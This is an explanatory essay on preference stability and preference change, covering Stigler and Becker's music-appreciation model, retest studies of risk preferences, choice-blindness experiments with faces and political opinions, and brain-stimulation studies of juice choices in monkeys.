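Stigler and Becker's best-known example is a person who likes good music more the more of it she hears. They assume that she wants what they call music appreciation, and that she listens to music only to produce it. Listening also builds her skill, so each later hour produces more appreciation than the one before.

Suppose Anna has ten free hours a week and spends t of them on music. Her appreciation is M = S × t, where S is her skill, and she has Z = 10 − t hours for everything else. Her utility function never changes:

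U = √M + √Z = √(S × t) + √(10 − t).

This is highest when t = 10S/(1 + S), so the hours she gives to music depend on her skill.

| Skill | Hours of music a week | Appreciation | Hours needed per unit of appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 |

In the model, Anna spends more time on music because each hour of listening now gives her more appreciation, though someone who saw only the hours would think she had fallen in love with music. In the full version, she also looks ahead. Listening now makes later hours more productive, so a young person has an extra reason to listen and an old person has less reason to keep up her skill.

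The result depends on how strongly Anna responds to the lower price. If her utility were log M + log Z, she would spend five hours on music however skilled she became. Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning in reverse to heroin. Each experience of euphoria reduces the user's capacity to produce more, so its price rises. A user whose demand hardly responds to price will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed.

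### Whether the theory only renames the change

A change in a person's tastes could explain any behaviour, and citing one usually ends the inquiry. An explanation based on prices has to follow rules that economists can check in other cases. For example, Stigler and Becker predict that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will mostly take money from addicts, while a tax on a good like music will mostly reduce how much people consume. They also predict that when a country's economy changes permanently, older people will change their habits less than younger people with the same tastes, because they have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new skills.

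The obvious objection is that "skill" may be taste under another name. Anna's utility function can also be written as

U = √S × √t + √(10 − t),

which is a function of her hours alone, with a weight on music that rises from 0.5 to 2. The two descriptions predict exactly the same choices, so no record of her listening could tell them apart. The theory is also strained by changes that involve no obvious skill. Callahan (2001), in an essay also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, observes that a person who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed.

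Stigler and Becker expected the charge that they were only changing the language. In their discussion of advertising, they insist that their version makes different predictions, for example that firms facing more competition may have more reason to advertise. But they also concede that they have "partly translated" unstable tastes into other variables. The translation is most useful when a researcher can measure skill separately from listening, perhaps by testing whether Anna notices when a theme returns in a different key. Otherwise it is too easy to infer the skill from the behaviour it is meant to explain. This problem became more pressing when Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) extended the idea to stocks of "personal" and "social" capital, built from past experience and from the influence of other people.

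Whether someone's preferences have been edited depends on what we describe them as preferences for. If a teacher trains Anna to listen to music, her preference for time spent listening changes, but her preference for appreciating music stays the same.

### Measuring the same people twice

Bozzola and Finger (2020) point out that stable risk preferences can mean either that people show the same attitude to risk every year or that their attitude depends in a constant way on changing circumstances. Stigler and Becker need only the second, weaker claim, so a change in someone's choices does not refute them. But if people's choices change a great deal and their circumstances don't account for it, Stigler and Becker's approach can explain little of the change.

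Researchers usually measure the stability of tastes with a retest correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly their relative positions between two dates and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, then repeated them with 109 of these people six months later. The measures included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they smoked, drank or gambled, and tasks, most of them for real money, such as choosing between lotteries. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for the self-descriptions, 0.65 for the reported habits and only 0.46 for the tasks.

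Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from all the measures, a single score for what the measures had in common. Its retest correlation of 0.85 suggests a lasting taste for risk, but the factor explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks. The average correlation between a self-description and a task was 0.06, and two different tasks correlated at only 0.08. So the most stable measure of risk preference is based on what people say about themselves, and it barely predicts what they choose in a laboratory when money depends on it. People may construct an answer on the spot in each task. Mata, Frey and colleagues later compared the two kinds of measure over periods of up to ten years, and they reported in a summary for the University of Basel that self-descriptions were again much more stable than lotteries.

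Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, collected the correlations from earlier studies. The table gives some of the larger ones.

| People | Preference | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 American business students | Risk | 3 weeks | 0.55 |
| 489 Swedish twins | Risk | 1 year | 0.48 |
| 666 Italian investors | Risk | 2 years | 0.13 |
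| 12,000 older Americans | Risk | Several years | 0.18 |
| 250 Americans on low incomes | Money now or later | 2 years | 0.40 |
| 196 Vietnamese | Contributing to a shared fund | 6 years | 0.12–0.28 |

Even these figures may overstate stability, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish. Opinions also differ on what counts as a high correlation. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, called their results remarkably stable. According to Chuang and Schechter, the study's correlations for risk were 0.36 to 0.68, among 53 Dutch students over five to ten weeks.

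Chuang and Schechter surveyed villages in Paraguay in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. Their measures of risk preference showed no significant correlation over time, even between 2007 and 2009, when they asked the same questions. Preferences between money now and money in a month seemed more stable, but the 2009 survey covered only two small villages and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no correlation. How much people gave in four versions of a sharing game in 2007 did not predict how much they gave in 2009. Answers to survey questions about trust were much more stable, although trust is partly a belief about other people.

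Many of the villagers, who had a median of five years of schooling, may have misunderstood the risk questions. They were asked to choose between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. Even after a second explanation, 19 per cent in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009 chose the certain sum, although the gamble could not pay less. Leaving these people out did not make the remaining answers any more consistent over time.

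### How noise lowers a retest correlation

A low retest correlation does not by itself show that anyone's taste has changed. Suppose a researcher measures taste for risk by counting how many risky options a person picks from ten pairs. Each person's taste is constant, and the variance of tastes across people is 4. Mood, guessing and misreading add noise to each score, also with a variance of 4 and independent from one day to another. Since the two scores have only the taste in common,

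retest correlation = variance of taste / (variance of taste + variance of noise) = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

So perfectly constant tastes could produce a correlation close to the average for Frey and colleagues' tasks. If the researcher averaged four sessions at each date, the variance of the noise would fall to 1 and the correlation would rise to 0.8.

If tastes do change, the retest correlation is the value expected under constant tastes multiplied by the correlation between people's true tastes at the two dates. A retest correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from a noisy test of constant tastes, or from a better test, one that would score 0.8 if tastes were constant, combined with a true correlation of 0.625. Varying the interval between tests can separate these explanations, because noise lowers the correlation as much after a month as after ten years, while changes in taste accumulate. With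 the better test and a true correlation of 0.8 from each year to the next, the retest correlation would be 0.64 after one year and 0.51 after two.

Chuang and Schechter saw no clear difference between short and long intervals in the earlier studies, which suggests that noise is the larger problem. They found the same for trust in fellow villagers among 39 people they surveyed in 2002, 2007 and 2010, though some drift could easily go undetected in such a small group. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. *Stability of risk preferences in the presence of misclassification* (2012) corrected statistically for wrongly recorded answers in a large German household survey, and still found risk preferences "relatively stable but far from constant".

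Noise also cannot explain why self-descriptions and tasks disagree. The standard correction for noise divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their retest correlations. With the averages from Frey and colleagues, it raises the correlation between self-descriptions and tasks from 0.06 to only about 0.11.

### Age, work and disasters

Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* and concluded that risk preferences are moderately stable, but not fixed, as economists usually assume. She suggests treating a person's risk preference as a distribution whose mean changes slowly with age or after a shock such as an economic crisis. The person's risk preference also varies around that mean with stress, emotions and self-control.

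A retest correlation can entirely miss slow changes in taste. People tend to become less willing to take risks as they get older, but if everyone's risk-tolerance score fell by two points, the correlation would be 1 because their relative positions would be the same.

The effects of particular events are harder to establish. *The (in)stability of farmer risk preferences* found that Swiss farmers' descriptions of their own risk taking correlated at 0.42 to 0.55 from one year to the next, and that farmers whose crops had suffered from extreme weather or pests became more willing to take some kinds of risk. *On the stability of preferences* found that people who became self-employed became much more willing to take risks, although many researchers had assumed that the willingness came first. Among the studies of natural disasters that Chuang and Schechter list, five found that survivors became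 more cautious, six found that they became less cautious, and two found no consistent effect. Most such studies have no measurements from before the disaster and no good comparison group. In Paraguay, where Chuang and Schechter had earlier measurements, losses of income, thefts and illness had no systematic effect on people's choices.

The villagers' luck in an earlier experiment showed weak signs of affecting their later choices. In 2002 they had bet on the roll of a die, and for each extra point on the die, a villager chose about 0.2 more risky options out of five in 2007. The roll had no effect on risky decisions outside the experiment, such as how many different crops to plant. The villagers had probably learned something about the researchers' games, and a researcher who looked only at the games would have mistaken this for a new taste for risk.

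### A model in which preferences do change

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who quits because she wants her friends to stop nagging her. At first she still craves cigarettes, but after some months she finds them repellent, though she has learned nothing new about smoking. Some formal models cannot represent her because they let preferences change only in response to news. In *Preference Change and Information Processing* (Liu, 2006), for instance, a person choosing between two flats adds points to one when she reads that the city will build a park nearby, and subtracts points when she hears that crime is rising there. By the definitions used here, she has changed her beliefs about the flat.

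Dietrich and List, who hold that preferences are real mental states, have a model that fits the smoker better. They assume that every option has many properties, only some of which motivate a person at a given time, and that she ranks options by weighing the motivating ones. Suppose that only flavour motivates Anna, and that coffee's flavour has a weight of 3 and tea's a weight of 2. She then starts to care about sleep, and high caffeine content, which has a weight of −2, begins to motivate her too. Coffee's total falls to 1, so she now prefers tea, although she always knew about the caffeine and the weights have not changed.

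The model requires Anna to be indifferent between two options that have the same motivating properties. If a new property starts to motivate her but neither option has it, her ranking of the two must not change. Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical condition on which sets of properties can motivate her, her rankings obey these two rules exactly when a single fixed way of weighing properties produces them all. The weights in the example add up, but the general model does not require that.

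A follower of Stigler and Becker could say that the fixed weighing is Anna's real taste. Her taste would then count as stable, but her ranking would still have changed without any change in prices, income or skill. Under the model, an editor who makes caffeine matter to Anna should also change how she ranks drinks he never mentioned, such as cola. For the same reason, he would struggle to put her off coffee alone unless he found a property that only coffee has.

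### Edits that noise hides or time undoes

Suppose a treatment raises Anna's taste for risk by two points on the ten-pair test. The noise in each of her two scores has a variance of 4, so the difference between them has a variance of 8. Almost half of untreated people would show a change of at least two points up or down, so her result alone would be very little evidence that the treatment worked. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 32 treated people and 32 untreated ones. Testing Anna many times before and after the treatment would also work, provided she did not just remember her earlier answers.

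An edit that shows up at first may still fade. In Schildberg-Hörisch's terms, a treatment could shift the mean of Anna's risk preference or only push her away from it for a while, as stress does, and the two would look the same on the day of treatment. Even a shift in the mean may not last if tastes drift. If a fifth of any displacement disappears each year, the two-point shift shrinks to 1.6 points after one year and about 1 after three. To judge whether this fading counts against the treatment, the researcher would have to follow untreated people over the same three years and see how quickly their tastes change.

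## People who defend choices they did not make

An experimenter can sometimes change what a person prefers by using only a card trick to mislead her about what she has just chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of these pairs, he had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, so the person picked up the face she had turned down.

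Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, leaving 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of these, or 13 per cent, at the time, and no more than 26 per cent if swaps they identified in a later interview are included. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to look than when they had only two or five seconds, but no more when the two faces were quite different. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

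People explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some people must have made up their reasons on the spot, which psychologists call confabulation. One man had picked a blonde woman but, when handed the swapped picture, said he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

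### Choosing between the same faces again

People can defend a choice without coming to prefer it. Psychologists had reported for decades that people like an option more after choosing it, but Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that noise in the ratings could produce this result. Suppose Anna gives two paintings similar ratings and then picks one. Her pick suggests that she liked it slightly more all along, so she will probably rate it higher next time even if choosing it changed nothing. In Chen and Risen's experiment, people who rated the paintings twice and then chose showed the same pattern as people who chose after the first rating and then rated them again. A swap avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which option the person believes she chose.

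In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, mostly students. Each person explained six choices, three of them swapped, and rated both faces in those pairs from 1 to 10. They then chose again between all the pairs, this time without tricks, and finally rated every face on its own.

| | Unswapped pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
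| Chose the same face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face just after the explanation | 1.49 points | −0.35 points |
| Lead of the originally chosen face at the end | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The difference between the two kinds of pair was 1.62 standard deviations in the first ratings and 0.73 in the last, which is large for an experiment of this kind. These figures include the swaps that people noticed, which were a third of the total. When people did not notice a swap, they chose their original face again only 43.8 per cent of the time.

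On average, the swap seems to have left people roughly indifferent between the two faces rather than reversing their preferences. The 43.8 per cent figure is about 35 choices out of 80, which is close to what tossing a coin would give, and by the end people rated the two faces in these pairs almost equally. Some may have reversed their preference while others kept it. People may also be more likely to miss a swap when their preference is weak, so the fairest measure of the effect is the fall from 93.3 to 56.6 per cent, because the experimenters picked the pairs to swap at random.

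People might also have come to like the rejected face because they spent longer looking at it. To test this, Johansson and colleagues had 20 people hold the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. These people kept to their original choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for another 20 people whose choices had been swapped. The difference only just reached statistical significance, in a test that treated several choices by one person as independent. Longer viewing could therefore explain part of the effect, and the evidence that it cannot explain all of it is fairly thin.

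### Political opinions a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used opinions instead of faces and followed people for longer. Volunteers at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with twelve proposals, such as returning schools from municipal to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so someone who had agreed now seemed to have disagreed. All the volunteers had to state the position shown, and half also had to explain it. Everyone rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

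The first experiment included 140 people, and the second, which repeated it, included 232. In both, people corrected about half of the altered answers. The table, calculated from Strandberg and colleagues' combined analysis of both experiments, shows how far people's later answers had moved towards the false ones.

| Response to the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
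|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, not asked to explain | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Corrected it, asked to explain | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Accepted it, not asked to explain | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Accepted it, asked to explain | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started. Among answers the tablet had not changed, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

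These comparisons are somewhat biased because people tended to accept false answers on questions where they were initially less confident. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem. By that measure, the alterations moved answers by 12 to 13 points after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. People accepted about half of the alterations, so if the ones they corrected had no effect, the lasting shift among accepted answers was about twice as large.

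The experiments also do not establish that explaining a false answer strengthens the change of opinion, though it may well do so. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations, so the false answers they accepted may have been on questions they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who spent longer defending it did not change their opinions more.

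### Whether people really miss the swap

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. People mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Once told about the trick, they identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and they seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them.

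The results were less clear when another 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. They mentioned 60 per cent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so people may have missed more of these swaps or forgotten which ones they had noticed. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened both at swaps they had mentioned and at those they had not.

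Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks. In the 2005 experiment, people who suspected something could sort through the photographs afterwards, and they identified few of the swaps. Many of them probably missed the trick. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates that poor memory for the original choice is not enough to explain this. Still, a person who notices the swap and politely defends the wrong face has not been misled about what she chose. If she later prefers that face, she may have knowingly changed her mind, perhaps because she hardly cared which face was prettier.

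### Why the preference changes

Johansson and colleagues favour an explanation based on self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. On this theory, people partly infer what they like from what they have done, much as they infer what other people like. Anna holds a photograph that she believes she chose, concludes that she must like that face, and chooses it next time. This fits the idea of constructed preference, except that she starts from a false belief about her own behaviour.

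Another possibility is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Anna likes one face, believes she chose the other, and eases the conflict by changing what she likes. In 2013 Johansson and colleagues preferred self-perception as the explanation because an eye-tracking study they were preparing had found that people's pupils did not widen at swaps they failed to notice. But Grassi and colleagues found wider pupils at unreported swaps in their own experiments, and they report that a 2023 study by Johansson's group did too. The main argument against dissonance is therefore much weaker.

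A simpler explanation is that people remember the false answer as their own and repeat it, without any change in what they like. Strandberg and colleagues note that accepting a false choice affects people's later memory of what they chose. Forgetting the false answer could explain why much of the effect disappeared within a week. The final face ratings count somewhat against this explanation, because people can't work out a score for each face just from remembering which one they chose. But they had already rated the same faces earlier in the session and could have remembered those scores. A better test would be to show them new faces that resemble the one they were handed, because a change in taste might affect how much they liked the new faces, while a remembered answer should not.

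People may also want to look consistent or agreeable to the experimenter. Johansson and colleagues reply that preferences changed much less after swaps that people noticed. But they could count a swap as noticed only if the person admitted it, so this control does not cover anyone who noticed and kept quiet. Grassi and colleagues report that compliance questionnaires have given mixed results. *The right face at the wrong place*, a 2023 study, adds that a liking for consistency does not seem to affect whether people notice swaps, but that nobody had tested whether it affects how much their preferences change.

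In an experiment described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people believed they were choosing between faces they had rated equally. The researchers then told them that their choices had been random. They still rated the "chosen" faces higher than before, although they no longer had any reason to appear consistent. A simple version of self-perception doesn't easily explain this either, because a random choice is no evidence of what a person likes. Perhaps inferring that they liked a face had already changed how it looked to them, and learning the truth did not undo that.

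### Changing minds by argument

Arguments are a more familiar way to change what people choose, but they often change only beliefs, as the news about the kiosk's beans did. If a campaigner persuades Anna to support national control of schools by telling her that municipalities fund them unfairly, she may care about fair funding as much as before. To edit her preference, the campaigner would have to make her care more about fairness, or less about local control.

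A researcher could tell which had happened by asking Anna which system she would prefer if both funded schools equally fairly. The researcher would ask before the conversation, just after it and some weeks later.

Arguing for a position can also change the speaker's own mind. In a 1954 experiment that Strandberg and colleagues describe, Janis and King had people argue for predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued for a prediction moved towards it more than people who did not, but this was a change in their beliefs about the future. A 2016 study by Broockman and Kalla may come closer to editing a utility function. Canvassers spent ten minutes encouraging people at their doors to take another person's perspective, and attitudes towards transgender people changed. An exercise like this could change how much someone cares about other people without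 telling her anything new, though it could also change what she believes about them.

The altered survey gave people no reasons and no information about schools, only a false belief about what they themselves had said. It is therefore unclear whether the result counts as an edit or as a change of belief. If people's new opinions had depended entirely on that false belief, telling them the truth should have restored the old ones. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the alterations only after the last survey, so their results don't show whether this would have happened.

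### How far the change reaches

People's choices between faces do well on the test of fit before the swap. They repeated 93 per cent of their unswapped choices, so they were plainly following something close to a ranking. After the swap, each person chose only once more between the swapped faces, so nobody knows whether she had a new ranking or would have gone on choosing at random. Offering her the same pair several more times, on different days, would show which.

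Altering one answer in this way does not seem to unsettle a person's other opinions. In the first political experiment, answers that the tablet had not altered moved by only about one point over the next few minutes.

There is less evidence that the effect transfers to new questions. In the face experiment, it carried over from choosing between two faces to rating them separately, but Strandberg and colleagues only asked people about the same proposals again. In earlier work that Johansson and colleagues cite, a week before a national election, altered survey answers strongly influenced how people said they would vote. This shows transfer to a new kind of question, but not to an actual vote. False beliefs about the more distant past may also affect behaviour. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people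 that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the researchers looked for effects on behaviour up to four months later.

How long the change in preference lasts varies between experiments. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also tested faces, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Strandberg and colleagues report that this experiment showed a change in preference at first but none after a week. In a different procedure, Sharot and colleagues had people "choose" between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, yet some of the resulting changes in preference remained three years later.

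Almost all of these preferences mattered very little to the people who held them. Picking a face had no lasting consequences, and the volunteers in the face and political experiments received their cinema tickets whatever they answered. People may be harder to fool when they care more. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85 per cent of swaps, and another in which adults detected almost every false answer about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. However, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that personal relevance made no difference. There must still be a limit somewhere, and Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012) concede in *Preference Change through Choice* that no psychological trick could make anyone favour a death sentence by having them choose it.

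## Electrical and ultrasound stimulation of the brain's value signals

Unlike card tricks and random numbers, which change people's choices through what they see and believe, an electrode changes the activity of brain cells directly and gives the subject no information. On the mental reading of utility, altering the right brain activity should push choices in a predictable direction. In one of the most direct tests of this idea, *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed small electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while rhesus monkeys chose between two fruit juices.

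### What a drop of grape juice is worth

A screen showed the monkey two offers as groups of coloured squares. The colour stood for the drink and each square for a drop. The monkey chose an offer by looking at it. In one trial, for example, it could have two drops of grape juice or six of peppermint tea.

Suppose a monkey can choose between one drop of grape juice and some amount of tea. It usually takes the juice when the alternative is one drop of tea, usually takes the tea when there are six drops, and is equally likely to take either when there are three. Its exchange rate is then three drops of tea for one of grape juice. An exchange rate is a utility function that covers only two goods.

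Monkeys don't always make the same choice when they see the same offers, so Ballesta and colleagues fitted a random utility model. If q is the number of drops of tea on offer for each drop of grape juice, the model's basic form is

P(tea) = Φ(η × ln(q/ρ)).

Here ρ is the exchange rate, η measures how sharply the monkey's choices respond to the amounts, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When q equals ρ, the probability is one half. A lower η means noisier choices.

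Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis had already found three groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that are active during such choices. One group signals the value of one of the juices on offer, another signals which juice the monkey chooses, and the third signals the value of the chosen juice. Most of the cells that signal an offer's value fire faster as the value rises.

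These signals also seem to follow changes in what a monkey wants. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between pairs of drinks as they drank their fill. At first, one monkey was indifferent between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice and a combination of 0.1 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape juice, so the grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant to it. It tired of grape juice faster than blackcurrant, and the same 0.3 ml became worth less and less blackcurrant juice. The responses of cells in its orbitofrontal cortex changed along with its preferences.

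But a signal can correlate with value without causing choices. The brain might use it for learning, attention or emotion instead. To find out whether it affects choice, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the monkey's choices change.

### One current, two juices

Exciting only the cells that signal the value of grape juice should make a monkey want it more, but these cells are mixed with the cells for other juices, so an electrode excites both kinds. Ballesta and colleagues got around this by using the way the cells adjust to the offers. Each group of cells spreads its full range of firing rates over the range of values its juice takes in that session, so when offers of grape juice vary widely in value, a small increase in firing stands for a large increase in value.

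Suppose the exchange rate is three and we measure value in drops of tea. The experimenters offer up to four drops of grape juice, so its value ranges from 0 to 12, and up to six drops of tea, so its value ranges from 0 to 6. A current raises the firing rate of both groups of cells by a tenth of their full range. This adds 1.2 to the value of every offer of grape juice and 0.6 to every offer of tea. One drop of grape juice now counts as 4.2, and the monkey needs 3.6 drops of tea to match it. The exchange rate has risen by

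0.1 × (12 − 6) = 0.6.

If the experimenters instead offer up to two drops of grape juice and up to twelve of tea, the same current adds 0.6 to the grape juice and 1.2 to the tea, and the exchange rate falls to 2.4. Whether the current makes grape juice more or less attractive relative to tea therefore depends on the range of amounts offered.

Ballesta and colleagues tested this prediction on two monkeys in 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. In about half of the trials, picked at random, they applied a 50-microamp current for the full second that both offers were on the screen. As predicted, the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range of values. The shift in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the ranges at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other. The ranges accounted for only about 28 and 8 per cent of the variation in the shifts, although errors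 in measuring each session's exchange rate would lower both figures. The average shift across sessions would not be very informative, because the current shifted choices towards different juices in different sessions.

In 33 cases, the experimenters ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer. The direction of the effect usually followed the change in the ranges, so it did not depend simply on the juices or the electrode's position. The current also made the monkeys respond faster. Monkeys tend to respond faster when they choose a more valuable offer, so this is what would be expected if the current raised the values of both juices.

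In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee suggested another explanation. The juice with the wider range was often the one the monkey chose more, so a monkey confused by the current might have fallen back on its usual choice. Ballesta and colleagues replied that the correlation was at least as strong in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often.

Even if the explanation based on ranges is right, the current acted more like a little extra juice added to every offer than like a stronger taste for one juice. In the worked example, it adds 1.2 to an offer of grape juice, whether that is one drop or four. With two drops of grape juice, the monkey would be indifferent at 6.6 drops of tea, or only 3.3 for each drop of grape juice.

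### Shifted values and noisier choices

A current could also change a monkey's choices by making them noisier. The table uses the formula above to give the probability that a monkey chooses tea over one drop of grape juice in three cases. Without a current, the monkey's exchange rate and η are both 3. The second case raises the exchange rate to 3.6, and the third doubles the noise, which halves η.

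| Drops of tea on offer | No current | Exchange rate raised to 3.6 | Noise doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 4% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 62% | 67% |
| 6 | 98% | 94% | 85% |

An experimenter who offered only four drops of tea could easily mistake noise for a change in value, because both would make the monkey choose tea less often, by similar amounts. With two drops, the monkey would choose tea less often if grape juice had gained value but more often if its choices had become noisier.

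In their other experiment, Ballesta and colleagues used stronger currents and showed the offers one at a time, for half a second each with a half-second gap. They applied at least 100 microamps, and usually 125, for 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, during the first offer in 29 sessions and during the second in 25. The exchange rate did not change systematically, but the monkeys became less likely to choose the offer shown during the current. When the current came during the second offer, their choices also became noisier.

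The bias may arise because a strong current replaces the normal output of some cells with a signal that doesn't vary with the offer. Suppose each offer is worth 3 and the current replaces the output of a fifth of the cells for each juice. The offer shown while the current is on loses a fifth of its normal signal, leaving 2.4. The other offer keeps its full 3 because the monkey sees it while the current is off. The artificial signal adds the same amount to both, so it cancels out.

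The extra noise is harder to interpret. The monkeys could compare the offers only once they had seen the second one, so the current may have disturbed the comparison. But a referee pointed out that strong currents can also excite nerve fibres that pass through the region, so the comparison might take place elsewhere. In response, Ballesta and colleagues removed a sentence claiming that the orbitofrontal cortex was directly involved in the comparison.

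*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) used much weaker currents than in earlier work, which are unlikely to spread beyond the region. Two monkeys received 5 to 15 microamps, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. The exchange rate stayed the same in both cases, but choices became noisier when the current came during the second offer. The monkeys made no more errors than usual, responded no more slowly, and were no more likely to repeat their last choice or favour one side of the screen. So the current seems to have disturbed their comparison of the two values without changing either value.

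Currents of 25 and 50 microamps did not make choices noisier, which is odd because both weaker and stronger currents did. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly excite cells that inhibit other cells, which would upset the balance needed for a comparison. They did not fix the exact number of sessions in advance.

Like the coffees Anna misses when she is short of sleep, the result of the 2022 experiment is noise and not an edit.

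### Rats, mice and the case against value

If choices depend on values in the orbitofrontal cortex, switching off the region should disrupt those choices. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the middle part of the region in rats and found no effect on how the rats chose between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. Switching off the middle part did disrupt another task, in which the rats had to do more and more work for each reward, which shows that the method worked.

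*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara and colleagues, 2020) reported a different result. With the region switched off, the mice chose more erratically and fell back on habits, such as taking the same juice as last time or always licking on one side. The difference may depend on which part of the region is switched off and on the details of the task, rather than on the species. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed another part of the orbitofrontal cortex to make economic decisions, along with a connected region deeper in the brain, the dorsomedial striatum.

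Gardner's results do not contradict the monkey experiments. Stimulation can show that activity in a region influences choice, but the animal might still choose normally without that region, perhaps by relying on another. The 2020 experiments therefore do not support the claim in WashU's press release about them, *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, that these values are "a necessary part of making a choice". The press release also quotes Padoa-Schioppa's guess that people probably use the same circuit to decide whom to marry.

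Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made a more radical objection in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They argued that the brain may not normally compute values on a common scale. An animal can learn directly what to do in a given situation, because actions that turn out well become more likely. People often choose by simple rules, such as taking the option that is best on the feature they care about most. In either case, a utility function might describe the choices even though nothing in the brain corresponded to it. For example, a monkey could learn to take tea whenever it saw more than three squares of tea for each square of grape juice. An experimenter would find an exchange rate of three squares of tea to one of juice, even if the monkey had never worked out what either drink was worth.

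Hayden and Niv also warned that a brain signal may rise with value only because it reflects something else that rises with value, such as attention. Single-cell recordings give this concern some support. Gardner and colleagues cite several studies in which cells in the orbitofrontal cortex did not seem to signal value separately from other information.

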